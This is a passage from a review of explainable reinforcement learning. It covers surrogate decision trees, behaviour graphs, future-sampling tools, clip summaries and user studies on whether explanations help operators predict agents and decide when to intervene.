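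How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to know. They can predict one action with the smaller tree by answering at most 15 questions. But to find out when a drone takes that action, they would have to collect every leaf with that action, and there might be hundreds.

### Surrogates for game-playing agents

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tried to fit surrogates to a few well-chosen states. They built on SILVER, an earlier method for agents with two actions. Their version reduces each game frame to 16 numbers, computes SHAP scores for those numbers, and uses the scores to sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks a state about equally far from both centres, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions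 in RoadRunner. It then queries the policy for the action in each of these states (the "RL-Guided Labeling" of the title), whereas the original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters.

The results were erratic. In MsPacman, one logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted inputs to score each action) had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree with a fidelity of 54.7% slightly outscored the agent it copied. Some of RoadRunner's 18 actions may have much the same effect, which would explain how the tree could choose different actions so often without losing points. An operator who used the tree to predict the agent's actions would still be wrong almost half the time. The choice of states is also questionable, because a state midway between two clusters of SHAP scores may not be near a decision boundary.

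Qian's follow-up, *ReShap*, dropped this selection and fitted the models to every state that the agents visited in 1,000 episodes. In MsPacman, trees earned almost the same return as two of the agents. In RoadRunner, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the agents' returns. In a simulated moon landing, a tree agreed with one agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed with that agent in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return.

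Linear regression did worst because it predicts the action's number. In the moon landing, 1 stands for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right. If similar states in the data are split evenly between left and right, the prediction is 2, so the lander fires the main engine, which the agent never used in those states.

*ReShap*'s trees are harder to read than the published diagrams suggest. The diagrams stop at depth 3, with at most eight leaves, but the scores are for the full trees, so they don't measure how well someone could predict the agent from a diagram. In the Atari games, the trees also split on features with no known meaning. One split, for example, is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The moon-landing trees split on physical quantities such as vertical speed, which an operator can look up.

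### A patchwork of linear controllers

Trees with fixed actions at their leaves fit on-off decisions well, but many controllers output a continuous force or speed. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the states into regions, each with its own linear function. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest (a Voronoi partition).

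The method starts with a single region and fits that region's function to recorded actions. It then uses the agent's critic, the network that estimates returns, to rate the function's actions in states some distance from the region's centre. It clusters the states where the actions are rated lowest, adds a new region at the centre of each cluster, and repeats. Like VIPER, the method requires value estimates.

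The critic's rating is a rough guide to where the copy is wrong. A nearly empty tank with high demand has a low expected return whatever the controller does, so the method may add regions there even if the copy already matches the policy. VIPER's weight avoids this by subtracting one return from another. Even so, using the critic reduced the number of regions. In the moon landing, a copy with about 56 regions earned an average return of 155, while a copy with randomly placed regions needed 152 of them to earn 161, and the original agent earned 162.

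A copy with few regions is easy to read. One copy for the hill-climbing car had three regions. In the region where the car starts, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is position and v is velocity. At x = −0.5, the car pushes left unless it is already moving right faster than about 0.016, so it builds up momentum by swinging back and forth. High on the right-hand slope, the car pushes right with full force.

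Copies are harder to interpret when the task is harder. A copy of a two-legged walker's policy had about 117 regions. With 24 inputs and four motors, that makes over 11,000 weights, more than twice as many as in the small policy network described earlier. Even with that many weights, the copy scored 226, while the agent scored 313. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give much insight.

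### A reactor cooling controller

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) fitted a tree to a controller for a simulated submarine reactor. When a coolant pump fails, water can still circulate because hot water rises and cold water sinks. The simulation had two loops, each with four heaters that stood in for the reactor. The agent kept as many heaters on as it could without exceeding a temperature limit, whatever the submarine's tilt. Its seven inputs were the tilt and, for each loop, the current temperature and the previous two.

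The team collected 6,000 state-action pairs and fitted a tree that used only the two current temperatures. Its accuracy reached 97% at depth 11. The tree also showed that the agent used six of the 256 possible heater combinations. One branch, which applies above 337.45 K (just below the 338 K limit), leaves a single heater on in one loop and all four on in the other.

The 97% applies only under the conditions of the sample. A tree without tilt as an input gives the same answer at every angle, although handling tilt is a large part of the controller's task. The figure is also an average over six actions, so it does not measure how well the tree predicts when heaters switch off. Montana and colleagues state that the tree is unusable for control because it leaves out five inputs, so it has no task score.

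They also found that the controller turns on all the heaters when one loop is very hot and the other cold. They consider this undesirable but largely harmless, because the physics of the system prevents such states. If the 6,000 pairs came from ordinary operation, however, the tree was fitted without data from those states, and the behaviour could come from the tree rather than the network. Querying the network in those states would show whether it does the same.

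### Explaining the copy or replacing the policy

This uncertainty is the main objection to surrogates, because what someone learns from a tree may not be true of the policy. Bastani and colleagues found a clear example. They extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a toy version of Pong, and both played perfectly in tests. They then used an automated proof tool to show that the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it. The network did not have this fault. Anyone who had studied the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly expected the network to fail this way, and would still not know whether it had other faults.

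The tree can instead replace the original policy and control the agent itself, which makes its explanation of the agent's behaviour exact. Bastani and colleagues corrected a fault in their tree by adding one question at the top, then proved in less than five seconds that the new version never loses.

An operator who must keep using the network can treat the tree's properties as hypotheses and test them on the network. In the drone study, for example, analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, and simulations with the original networks differed from the tree results by less than 0.6 percentage points on the properties tested. This supports the safety estimate, but it does not show that the tree predicts each drone's next move.

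Replacing the network can also reduce performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks such as cart-pole, the trees did almost as well as the agents, and in one moon-landing task the tree did better. On tasks with many joints to coordinate, the trees earned about half as much reward as the agents.

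| Task | Surrogate | Size | Agent's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Tree, Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Cart-pole | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 500 | 488 |
| Two-legged walker (BipedalWalker) | Linear regions, Deproost and colleagues | 117 regions | 313 | 226 |
| Two-legged walker (Walker2d) | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
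| Half-cheetah | Tree, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Half-cheetah | Tree, Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree kept 96% of the original agent's score, but it was about five times as large as Ringer and Tokic's and copied a much weaker agent. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored higher despite keeping only 56%. The share of the score that a copy keeps therefore depends on how good the original was. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that approximates the original badly also performs badly, and proposes training a tree policy from the start. That may produce a better controller, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to understand an existing network.

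Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their trees by removing the least-visited branches first. They restored any branch whose removal reduced the reward too much, because a rarely visited branch can be crucial. In a moon-landing task with continuous engine control, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 90% as much as the agent. This fell to 62% with 126 leaves but rose to 78% with 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that some of these differences may be due to chance. Because the method checks only reward, the smaller trees may also match the agent's behaviour less closely.

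Some drawbacks of the simpler model may not affect its score. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced a cart-pole network, which applied smoothly varying force, with a tree that could choose only from fixed levels. The pole stayed up, but the tree switched rapidly back and forth between levels. The two controllers would score equally on a test that recorded only whether the pole fell, although a real motor would probably wear out sooner under the tree.

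## Summarising what the agent does over time

Rules and surrogate models predict one action at a time, but an operator deciding whether to take over needs to know what will happen over the next few minutes. Small errors add up over a sequence. If a model is right on 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it predicts all 20 steps of a sequence correctly only about 36% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, so the true figure may be far from 36%. A model that is wrong at every step of one run in 20 and perfect in the others gets 95% of the sequences right, while a model that makes exactly one mistake in every run gets none right. Both score 95% on single steps, so testing how well a model predicts sequences requires scoring whole sequences.

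The operator often doesn't need to know every step. For a robot that lays a table, a summary such as "it fetches the bowl, carries it to the tray and sometimes drops it" may be enough, although it covers hundreds of motor commands. Several methods therefore group steps into larger units and estimate how one unit leads to the next.

### Grouping states that the agent treats alike

An early example is the Abstract Policy Graph, which Topin and Veloso introduced in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each node is a set of states in which the agent behaves alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the next step leads from one set to another. Earlier work had relied on a person to form such groups. This method forms them automatically:

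1. Take a log of transitions and discard any in which the current policy would have chosen a different action.
2. Sort the remaining states by the agent's action.
3. In each group, score how much each yes-or-no feature matters to the expected return.
4. Split the group that contains the highest-scoring feature into states where that feature is true and states where it is false. Repeat until no feature scores above a threshold.
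5. Count how often each group led to each other group, and divide by the number of transitions that started in the first.

The score of feature f within a group is

I_f = |q₀ − q₁| × √(p₀ p₁),

where p₀ is the share of the group's states in which the feature is false, q₀ is the average expected return in those states, and p₁ and q₁ are the same quantities for states in which it is true. Because the score uses expected returns, the method needs more than black-box access.

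Suppose 80% of the states in the compressor controller's "off" group have low demand, with an average expected return of −10, and the other 20% have high demand and a full tank, with an average of −20. Demand then scores 10 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 4. With a threshold of 1, the method splits the group, and the graph has three nodes: "on", "off with low demand" and "off with high demand and a full tank". If 100 of the 1,000 logged minutes in the last node were followed by "on", the arrow from that node to "on" has a probability of 0.1.

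A supervisor can follow the arrows to find the likely next actions, look for loops, and check which features don't affect the agent's decisions. But each arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a node. In the example, the graph gives a 10% chance of a start in the next minute whatever the pressure. A real tank drains steadily while demand is high, so the compressor would start almost at once from 7.05 bar and much later from 7.9 bar.

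The method can also fail to separate a rare condition from a larger group. If a feature is true in 1% of a group's states and lowers the expected return by 10, it scores just under 1, so the method would not split on it at the same threshold.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task in which the agent makes one item out of others. They computed the policies without a neural network, using value iteration, an exact method for problems with few enough states. With 15 items, the task had 32,768 states. Given a sample of 10% of the states, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered.

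They also used the graph to predict the agent's action several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently right when every action had a fixed result. When making an item randomly did or did not use up its ingredients, accuracy fell steadily the further ahead they predicted. The graphs stayed small even for tasks with more than a billion states, but the team had not yet finished testing whether people could use them.

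### Building a graph from robot rollouts

Yes-or-no features are hard to come by when a robot works from camera images. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, avoid them by using the policy's own embeddings, the lists of numbers that its first layers compute from each observation. Their method is therefore not strictly black-box. Nor is it a study of reinforcement learning, since the robots learned by imitating human demonstrations. The steps would be the same for an agent trained on reward, though, so the method is still relevant here:

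1. Record the policy's embedding at every time step of every rollout.
2. Average the embeddings over a sliding window, because single steps are noisy.
3. Compress the averages to fewer dimensions and sort them into K clusters. Each cluster counts as one behaviour.
4. Merge neighbouring windows from the same cluster into a segment, which reduces each rollout to a short sequence such as "reach, grasp, carry".
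5. Combine the sequences into one graph, with a start node, a node for each behaviour, and end nodes for success and failure.

The weight of an arrow from behaviour u to behaviour v is the share of departures from u that went to v:

w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σ count(u → any next node).

Each behaviour also has a success rate, which is the share of rollouts containing it that ended in success. Each node's colour shows this rate on a scale from red to green, and frequently visited nodes are larger. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes a caption for each node from sample frames. Users can click on a node or an arrow to watch the rollouts that passed through it.

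Consider an invented robot that takes a bowl from a shelf and carries it to a tray. In 100 rollouts, it uses the top shelf 50 times and succeeds in 45 of them. It uses the bottom shelf 50 times, grips the bowl badly, and succeeds in only 15. Every rollout passes through "carry", and 60 of the 100 succeed, so the arrow from "carry" to success has a weight of 0.6. To estimate the probability of a path, we multiply the weights along it:

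| Path | Rollouts | Actual share | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top shelf, carry, success | 45 | 45% | 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Top shelf, carry, failure | 5 | 5% | 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 20% |
| Bottom shelf, carry, success | 15 | 15% | 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Bottom shelf, carry, failure | 35 | 35% | 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 20% |

The products are wrong because they rely on the Markov assumption that only the current node affects what comes next. Once the robot is carrying the bowl, the graph gives the same chance of failure for both shelves, although failures were seven times as common with the bottom shelf.

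Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and offer prefix trees as an alternative. A prefix tree has a separate node for each history, so "carry" after the top shelf and "carry" after the bottom shelf are different nodes, and the probabilities match the counts exactly. But the tree grows with the number of different orders in which the robot does things, and each branch is based on fewer rollouts.

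The success rates come from whole rollouts, so the operator can also use them to detect the problem in the ordinary graph. "Bottom shelf" has a success rate of 30%, while the arrows that follow it imply 60%. The operator can tell from a gap like this that the agent's earlier behaviour still affects what happens later.

The default setting hides branches with a probability below 2% to keep the trees readable. With 60 rollouts, this removes any branch that occurred in only one rollout (1.7%). An operator who worries about rare failures should look at the hidden branches as well.

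### How good are the nodes?

The graph's usefulness depends on whether the clusters correspond to behaviours that a person would recognise. Bauer and colleagues compared the segments with subtasks, taking each opening or closing of the gripper as the approximate end of a subtask. The F1 score is 1 when every segment closely matches a subtask and no subtask is missing. It averaged 0.23 for policy embeddings, 0.13 for the robot's readings of its own position, and 0.11 for features from a general-purpose image model.

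All of these scores are low, and the advantage of the policy embeddings disappeared with UMAP, the team's default compression method. With UMAP, the embeddings scored 0.16, the position readings 0.18 and the image features 0.17. A tester with only black-box access might therefore do about as well with recorded readings, although the team found the graphs that used policy embeddings with UMAP easiest to read.

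The team also used the graphs to estimate how far each rollout had progressed through its task, in 43 sets of rollouts. The estimates followed the true order of events better than three alternatives did, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.77 for the next best. They were no better than the best alternative at separating successful rollouts from failed ones. Given a random pair of one success and one failure, the graph's final estimate ranks the success higher about 80% of the time, against 82% for the alternative. The method also requires the duration of each segment, so it would need changes before it could warn an operator during a run.

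### Graphs compared with videos

Bauer and colleagues tested the graphs with 18 people on three real robot tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. For each task, participants studied 60 rollouts and chose what kind of extra demonstrations the robot should learn from. They used a graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other, then chose between the two displays for the third. Sixteen of the 18 chose the graph.

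Participants rated their time pressure 40.3% lower and their effort 37.6% lower with the graph than with videos. These ratings don't measure how many minutes the graph saved.

Participants' decisions were no better with the graph than with videos. The team had already retrained the robot on 30 extra demonstrations of each kind, so they could compare each participant's choice with the best one. On average, the chosen option's success rate fell short of the best by 7.9 percentage points with the graph and by about 7 with videos. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points in the graph's favour to 8.5 points against it, so the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect either way. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference to the robot, so there was little basis for telling good choices from bad ones.

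The study is good evidence that people find the graphs more convenient than videos, but its participants were not asked to predict what the robot would do next.

### Sampling futures from the current state

An operator may need to predict the agent's behaviour in only one situation. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), which builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. SPOT draws 100 actions from the policy's probabilities and counts how often each occurs. It then simulates one step for each distinct action, and repeats the process in every new state until the tree is three steps deep.

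The test agent controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. It chooses among four signal phases every five seconds, so a tree three decisions deep covers 15 seconds and has at most 64 end points. A tree ten decisions deep could have more than a million.

The program predicts the likely future by following the most frequently sampled action at each step. It also follows a path that starts with the second most frequent action. It then compares rewards, value estimates and queues along the two paths and advises the operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

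In one test, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane beyond the range of the junction's sensors. The agent's inputs looked normal, and it strongly favoured one phase. SPOT advised the operator to intervene because another phase led to better traffic in the simulation. Gozlan and Goldman point out that SHAP scores, which explain only the current decision, did not reveal the problem.

This advantage probably depends on the simulator. If the simulation continues from the true state of the road, it includes the blocked lane even though the sensors miss it. A real control room would have to build its simulation from sensor data, so the simulated traffic might flow normally. The case study illustrates only two decisions, too few to show how often the advice would reduce waiting.

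The way SPOT samples actions can also mislead. In use, the traffic agent always takes its most probable action. If the policy gives one phase a probability of 60% and another 40%, about 40 of the 100 samples will be a phase that the agent would never choose in that state. The most frequent action in the sample is usually the one the agent would take, and Gozlan and Goldman prove that it almost certainly will be if the sample is large enough. But with 100 samples and probabilities of 52% and 48%, the most frequent action is wrong about a third of the time. Reading the most probable action directly from the policy would avoid this error.

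For agents that estimate returns instead of probabilities, SPOT converts the estimates with a softmax function, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b. The resulting probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards. Estimates of 1 and 2 become probabilities of 27% and 73%. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the estimates to 10 and 20, and the less favoured action then almost never appears in the tree, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

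SPOT covers chance events in the environment less thoroughly, because it simulates only one result for each action. If an action causes a traffic jam one time in ten, nine trees out of ten will show no jam after it. Running the simulator several times per action would fix this but take more computation.

Operators without a simulator could try to train one. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a method that trains a model of the environment alongside the agent and then runs the agent inside that model. The model must predict the kind of input the agent receives, which is difficult for inputs such as a self-driving car's camera images.

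### Picking out the moments that matter

A summary can also consist of clips of the agent acting, with no diagram. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects these clips using the importance measure described earlier, the gap between the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions.

The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps a list of five clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the list, the program replaces that state's clip with a clip of the new state. Each clip lasts 40 steps, including ten after the important state, so viewers see what led up to the decision and what followed.

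The five most important moments may all be alike. For the compressors, they might be five evenings when the pressure fell to 6.1 bar. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one on the list, so a less important clip of a different kind can stay on the list. But this depends on the order of events. If five low-pressure clips already fill the list, a less important clip of another kind can't replace any of them.

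Amir and Amir found that the clips helped people pick the better of two Pac-Man agents. But a summary made for that purpose leaves out much of what an operator needs, including routine behaviour and how often the selected situations arise. Someone who watched only the low-pressure evenings would not learn when the second compressor runs on an ordinary day.

As noted earlier, a badly trained agent may rank its worst mistakes as unimportant. The measure is also sensitive to actions that no sensible agent would take. If the compressor controller could also empty the tank, the gap in value between the best and worst actions would be large in nearly every state, even where "on" and "off" were equally good.

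Two agents can also produce similar summaries while differing widely in overall ability. *I Don't Think So* (2021) explains that this happens when they act alike in the most important states but differ elsewhere. Amitai and colleagues add that the designer of a summary system decides what counts as important, a choice that ASQ-IT leaves to the user.

### Describing strategies in temporal logic

Temporal logic can also describe what an agent tends to do over time, in formulas that translate into short sentences. Strict formulas are often too demanding, since an agent that advances 95% of the time will still break "always advance" in most long runs. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses softer formulas, such as "advance at least 90% of the time".

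They recorded 1,000 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II for each of three agents: one with hand-written rules, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that acted at random. They described each battle with 51 hand-built features, such as "friendly aircraft are present", and grouped similar battles into clusters. In each cluster, they searched for formulas that fitted the agent much better than the random one. The score was

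D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the share of the agent's battles in which the formula holds and q is the share of the random agent's, and p must be at least as large as q. A formula that holds in 90% of the agent's battles and 10% of the random agent's scores 1.76. One that holds in 90% of both scores zero.

The formulas agreed well with the hand-written rules, a useful check because the correct answer was known. They were less consistent for the trained agent. According to one formula, once the agent had aircraft, it attacked with them for at least 90% of the next 100 steps. The formula scored highly because the random agent almost never behaved this way, but it held in only 39% of the battles in its cluster. An operator who always expected this behaviour would be wrong more often than right, so p, the share of battles in which a formula holds, is more useful for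 prediction than the score.

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, put probabilities into the formulas themselves. Their program searches for a short formula that is true of every policy in a "good" set and false of every policy in a "bad" set. On a simulated frozen lake, the formula "the probability of always avoiding holes is above 0.76" separated agents trained to reach a campsite without falling into holes from agents trained only to reach it. The program sets this threshold halfway between the lowest probability in the good set and the highest in the bad set, so 0.76 is not an estimate for any one agent.

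The calculation requires a complete model of how each policy moves through the environment, which a log of rollouts can only approximate. The formulas also leave out whatever the two sets have in common. In one test, the good agents had to visit one campsite and then another. The program returned high probabilities of visiting each campsite but omitted the order, because the visits alone distinguished the good agents from the bad ones. That would suit someone checking whether a new version of a controller is worse than the last, but an operator waiting at the second campsite would also need to know the order.

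## Whether explanations help people predict the agent

An operator may read a high-fidelity explanation and still predict the agent wrongly, and many researchers never test for this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study.

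### What the studies measure

In some studies, people predict the agent's next action. In others, they pick out a flawed agent or the better of two. In a few, they say when they would trust the agent and when they would step in. In many, they simply report how well they think they understand the agent, how much they trust it, or how satisfied they are with the explanation.

Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. Suppose a faulty controller leaves the second compressor off at 6.1 bar with high demand. A trainee who has seen this before may predict the action, and so pass a prediction test, without realising that the pressure is about to fall below 6 bar. An experienced colleague may fail the test because they don't expect the action, but will start the compressor by hand as soon as they see that the controller has left it off.

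*ReShap* gave 50 people states from MsPacman and a decision tree fitted to the agent, and asked them which action the tree gives. This tests whether people can read the tree, but predicting the agent also requires the tree to match the agent. The power-grid tree described earlier matched its controller in 78.3% of test states. Someone who reads that tree correctly 90% of the time would predict the controller only about 70% of the time, if reading mistakes are independent of the tree's errors and rarely cancel them out.

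### Predicting the next action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 university students with no background in AI could predict an agent's choices in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. The students predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group received no explanation. The others received saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates), bars that split the agent's expected future reward by type, or both.

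Students who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group when they wrote down how the agent worked. Eight students, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a quirk from the agent's training, which was that it predicted penalties for hitting its own side when it was attacking enemies.

The explanations had no such overall benefit for predictions. Accuracy depended mainly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without explanations. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat random guessing. At three more, the control group did best and the students with both explanations did worst. At one of these, a control student correctly assumed that the agent would attack the enemy with the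 lowest health, while students with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Each explanation came after the prediction, so it could help only if students applied it to later situations. An operator has to do the same, so this is a suitable test, but 14 decisions may be too few to learn from.

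Other results are mixed. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's next move from either screenshots or saliency maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues review this study and Anderson's in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021) and find no clear advantage for saliency maps in either. They also describe two more encouraging studies, in which people watched examples chosen so that a computer model could reconstruct the policy from them. Predictions improved when the model generalised from examples much as people do, but people seem to generalise differently in different settings. Boggess and colleagues' filtered explanations of robot teams also led to good predictions, while Frost and colleagues' counterfactual videos mostly kept people from being misled.

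In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy game players multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. The players answered all eight questions correctly with a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another, but only four out of eight with SHAP scores and the option to look back at earlier states. If each player answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight, so Zhang and colleagues present the result as exploratory. The questions also covered how the game would develop, which depends on the opponent as well as the agent.

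Scores from different prediction tests are hard to compare because the number of possible answers varies. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares Anderson's data with a study that had 144 possible actions, where a random guess would be right only 0.7% of the time. With so many options, a near miss may also be good enough. If an operator predicts that a compressor will run at 61% of full speed and it runs at 60%, the prediction is useful, but it would be marked wrong if only exact matches counted. The tester should decide on a tolerance before the test.

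### Spotting a flawed agent

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, chose a different task because Anderson's group had found prediction so difficult. They trained two agents to play the Atari game Space Invaders and hid the player's own ship from one of them. Both agents scored about the same. Sixty non-experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and tried to say which was faulty. They then studied 20 game images, ten per agent, each paired with a counterfactual image, and answered again.

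Half the participants saw counterfactuals from a generative model, which changes the original image as little as possible. The other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded frames.

| | Generated images | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found the faulty agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
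| Also named the exact fault afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the exact fault from the videos alone. The generated images made it visible because they never moved the ship when they changed the faulty agent's action. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people could not tell which difference mattered. The drop from 63% to 47% in the group shown real frames could be due to chance, but that group clearly did not improve as the other did. Someone guessing both the agent and the fault would be right 12.5% of the time, not far below the 17% for the group shown real frames.

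Olson and colleagues used a special setting for the faulty agent so that its generated images would change visibly, and this could have made the two agents' images look different for reasons unrelated to the fault. Participants also knew that one agent was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four. The result still shows that a good counterfactual can reveal a fault that people miss when they watch the agent play.

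Huber and colleagues tested clip summaries with 133 online workers. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and asked the workers which of two agents they would rather have play for them, paying a small bonus for picking the higher-scoring one. One group saw five clips chosen at random from the agent's play, and the other saw five chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which gives priority to moments when the choice of action matters most. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips.

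Without saliency maps, workers chose the better agent in 70% of comparisons after watching the HIGHLIGHTS clips and in 54% after watching the random ones. Guessing would score 50%. With saliency maps, the figures were 71% and 65%, and the difference was no longer significant. The HIGHLIGHTS clips also helped workers identify which objects mattered to each agent, with or without saliency maps. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either task, and fewer than a third of the workers' explanations of their answers mentioned them.

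Some people in the pilot studies wrongly concluded from the maps that an agent was good if its attention was spread over the screen, because it seemed to consider more information. Such an agent had not yet learned what was important.

### Why people may only think they understand

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions about an agent's actions. It fits a decision tree to the policy and draws the tree's conditions as a diagram. For a "why" question, it shows the conditions that lead to the action in the current state. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the conditions for both. For "when", it shows the three branches that cover the most states, so it can leave out rare conditions.

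Ten computer science graduate students compared PolicyExplainer's diagrams with text explanations from Hayes and Shah's method, using the taxi game. They read explanations of each kind and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood. All ten preferred the diagrams and rated them 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, being easy to process and increasing their trust. Several students gave up on the text explanations because they were so long.

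This is good evidence that the diagrams are easier to read, but the team didn't check whether the students understood the agent. Another of the team's simulations would have suited such a check, because its robot can carry two boxes but only ever picks up one at a time. The team could have shown students the robot carrying one box and standing next to a second box, and asked what it would do.

Explanations can get higher ratings without improving prediction, because a wrong explanation can be short, clear and plausible. "The second compressor runs when demand is high" is easier to read than the full rule, which also includes pressure, so an operator may rate it more highly. The operator would discover the omission only by predicting some actions and seeing the results. In Olson's study, everyone reported that the explanations were useful, including the group that found the faulty agent less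 often afterwards.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. Their suggested tests include predicting the agent's next actions, naming its goal, and finding a change to the state that would change its action. They also recommend a comparison group without explanations, since people may guess well without help. They point out that predicting a single action may reveal little about an agent that takes thousands, and that this test can't be used for explanations that already state the next action. The first problem is less serious for the compressors, because a machine starting is the event an operator wants to anticipate.

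Towers and colleagues used one of these ideas in a study with 100 online workers. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. The workers saw a game image with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would score 25%. They also rated their confidence in each answer and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each type of explanation had helped them understand.

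| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the sentence helped them little, if at all. The reward forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. That accuracy came mainly from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative forecast rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign.

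The study confirms the earlier doubts about saliency maps and self-reports. Towers and colleagues also cite two other studies in which people were confident but performed poorly. However, the task in their own study was to name a goal, and someone who knows that an agent's goal is to survive may still not know whether it will turn left or right. The poor result for the sentence also shows that knowing the next action reveals little about the goal.

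### Knowing when to step in

Researchers have tested this outcome less directly. According to Huber and colleagues, an earlier study found that clips of critical moments helped people decide whether to trust an agent in particular situations. But an operator also has to notice a critical moment among thousands of ordinary ones.

Suppose an operator recognises 90% of an agent's mistakes and wrongly suspects 5% of its good decisions. In a test where half the decisions are mistakes, about 95% of the operator's interventions would be justified. If only one in 1,000 decisions is a mistake, the operator would intervene about 51 times per 1,000 decisions, and only about one of those would be justified. Tests that contain many mistakes can therefore make an explanation look much more useful than it would be in real use.

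Frequent warnings also use up an operator's attention. The 2021 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition organised by the French grid operator RTE, accounted for this in its rules. Agents ran a simulated electricity grid and could send alarms to a human operator when they had little confidence in their coming actions. With each alarm, the agent specified the region where it expected trouble. Each alarm used part of an attention budget that refilled slowly, so an agent could not warn the operator all the time.

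The score combined the cost of running the grid with marks for the alarms. An agent that kept the grid running until the end of a scenario received full marks for its alarms. When the grid failed, an agent lost marks if it had given no warning. It did better if it had sent an alarm at a useful time before the failure and named the right region.

These rules reward agents for recognising their own limits, but they represent the operator as a number that goes up and down, so they don't test whether a person could have understood the alarm and saved the grid in time. They are also lenient about false alarms, because an agent that gets through a scenario receives full marks however many unnecessary alarms it raised.

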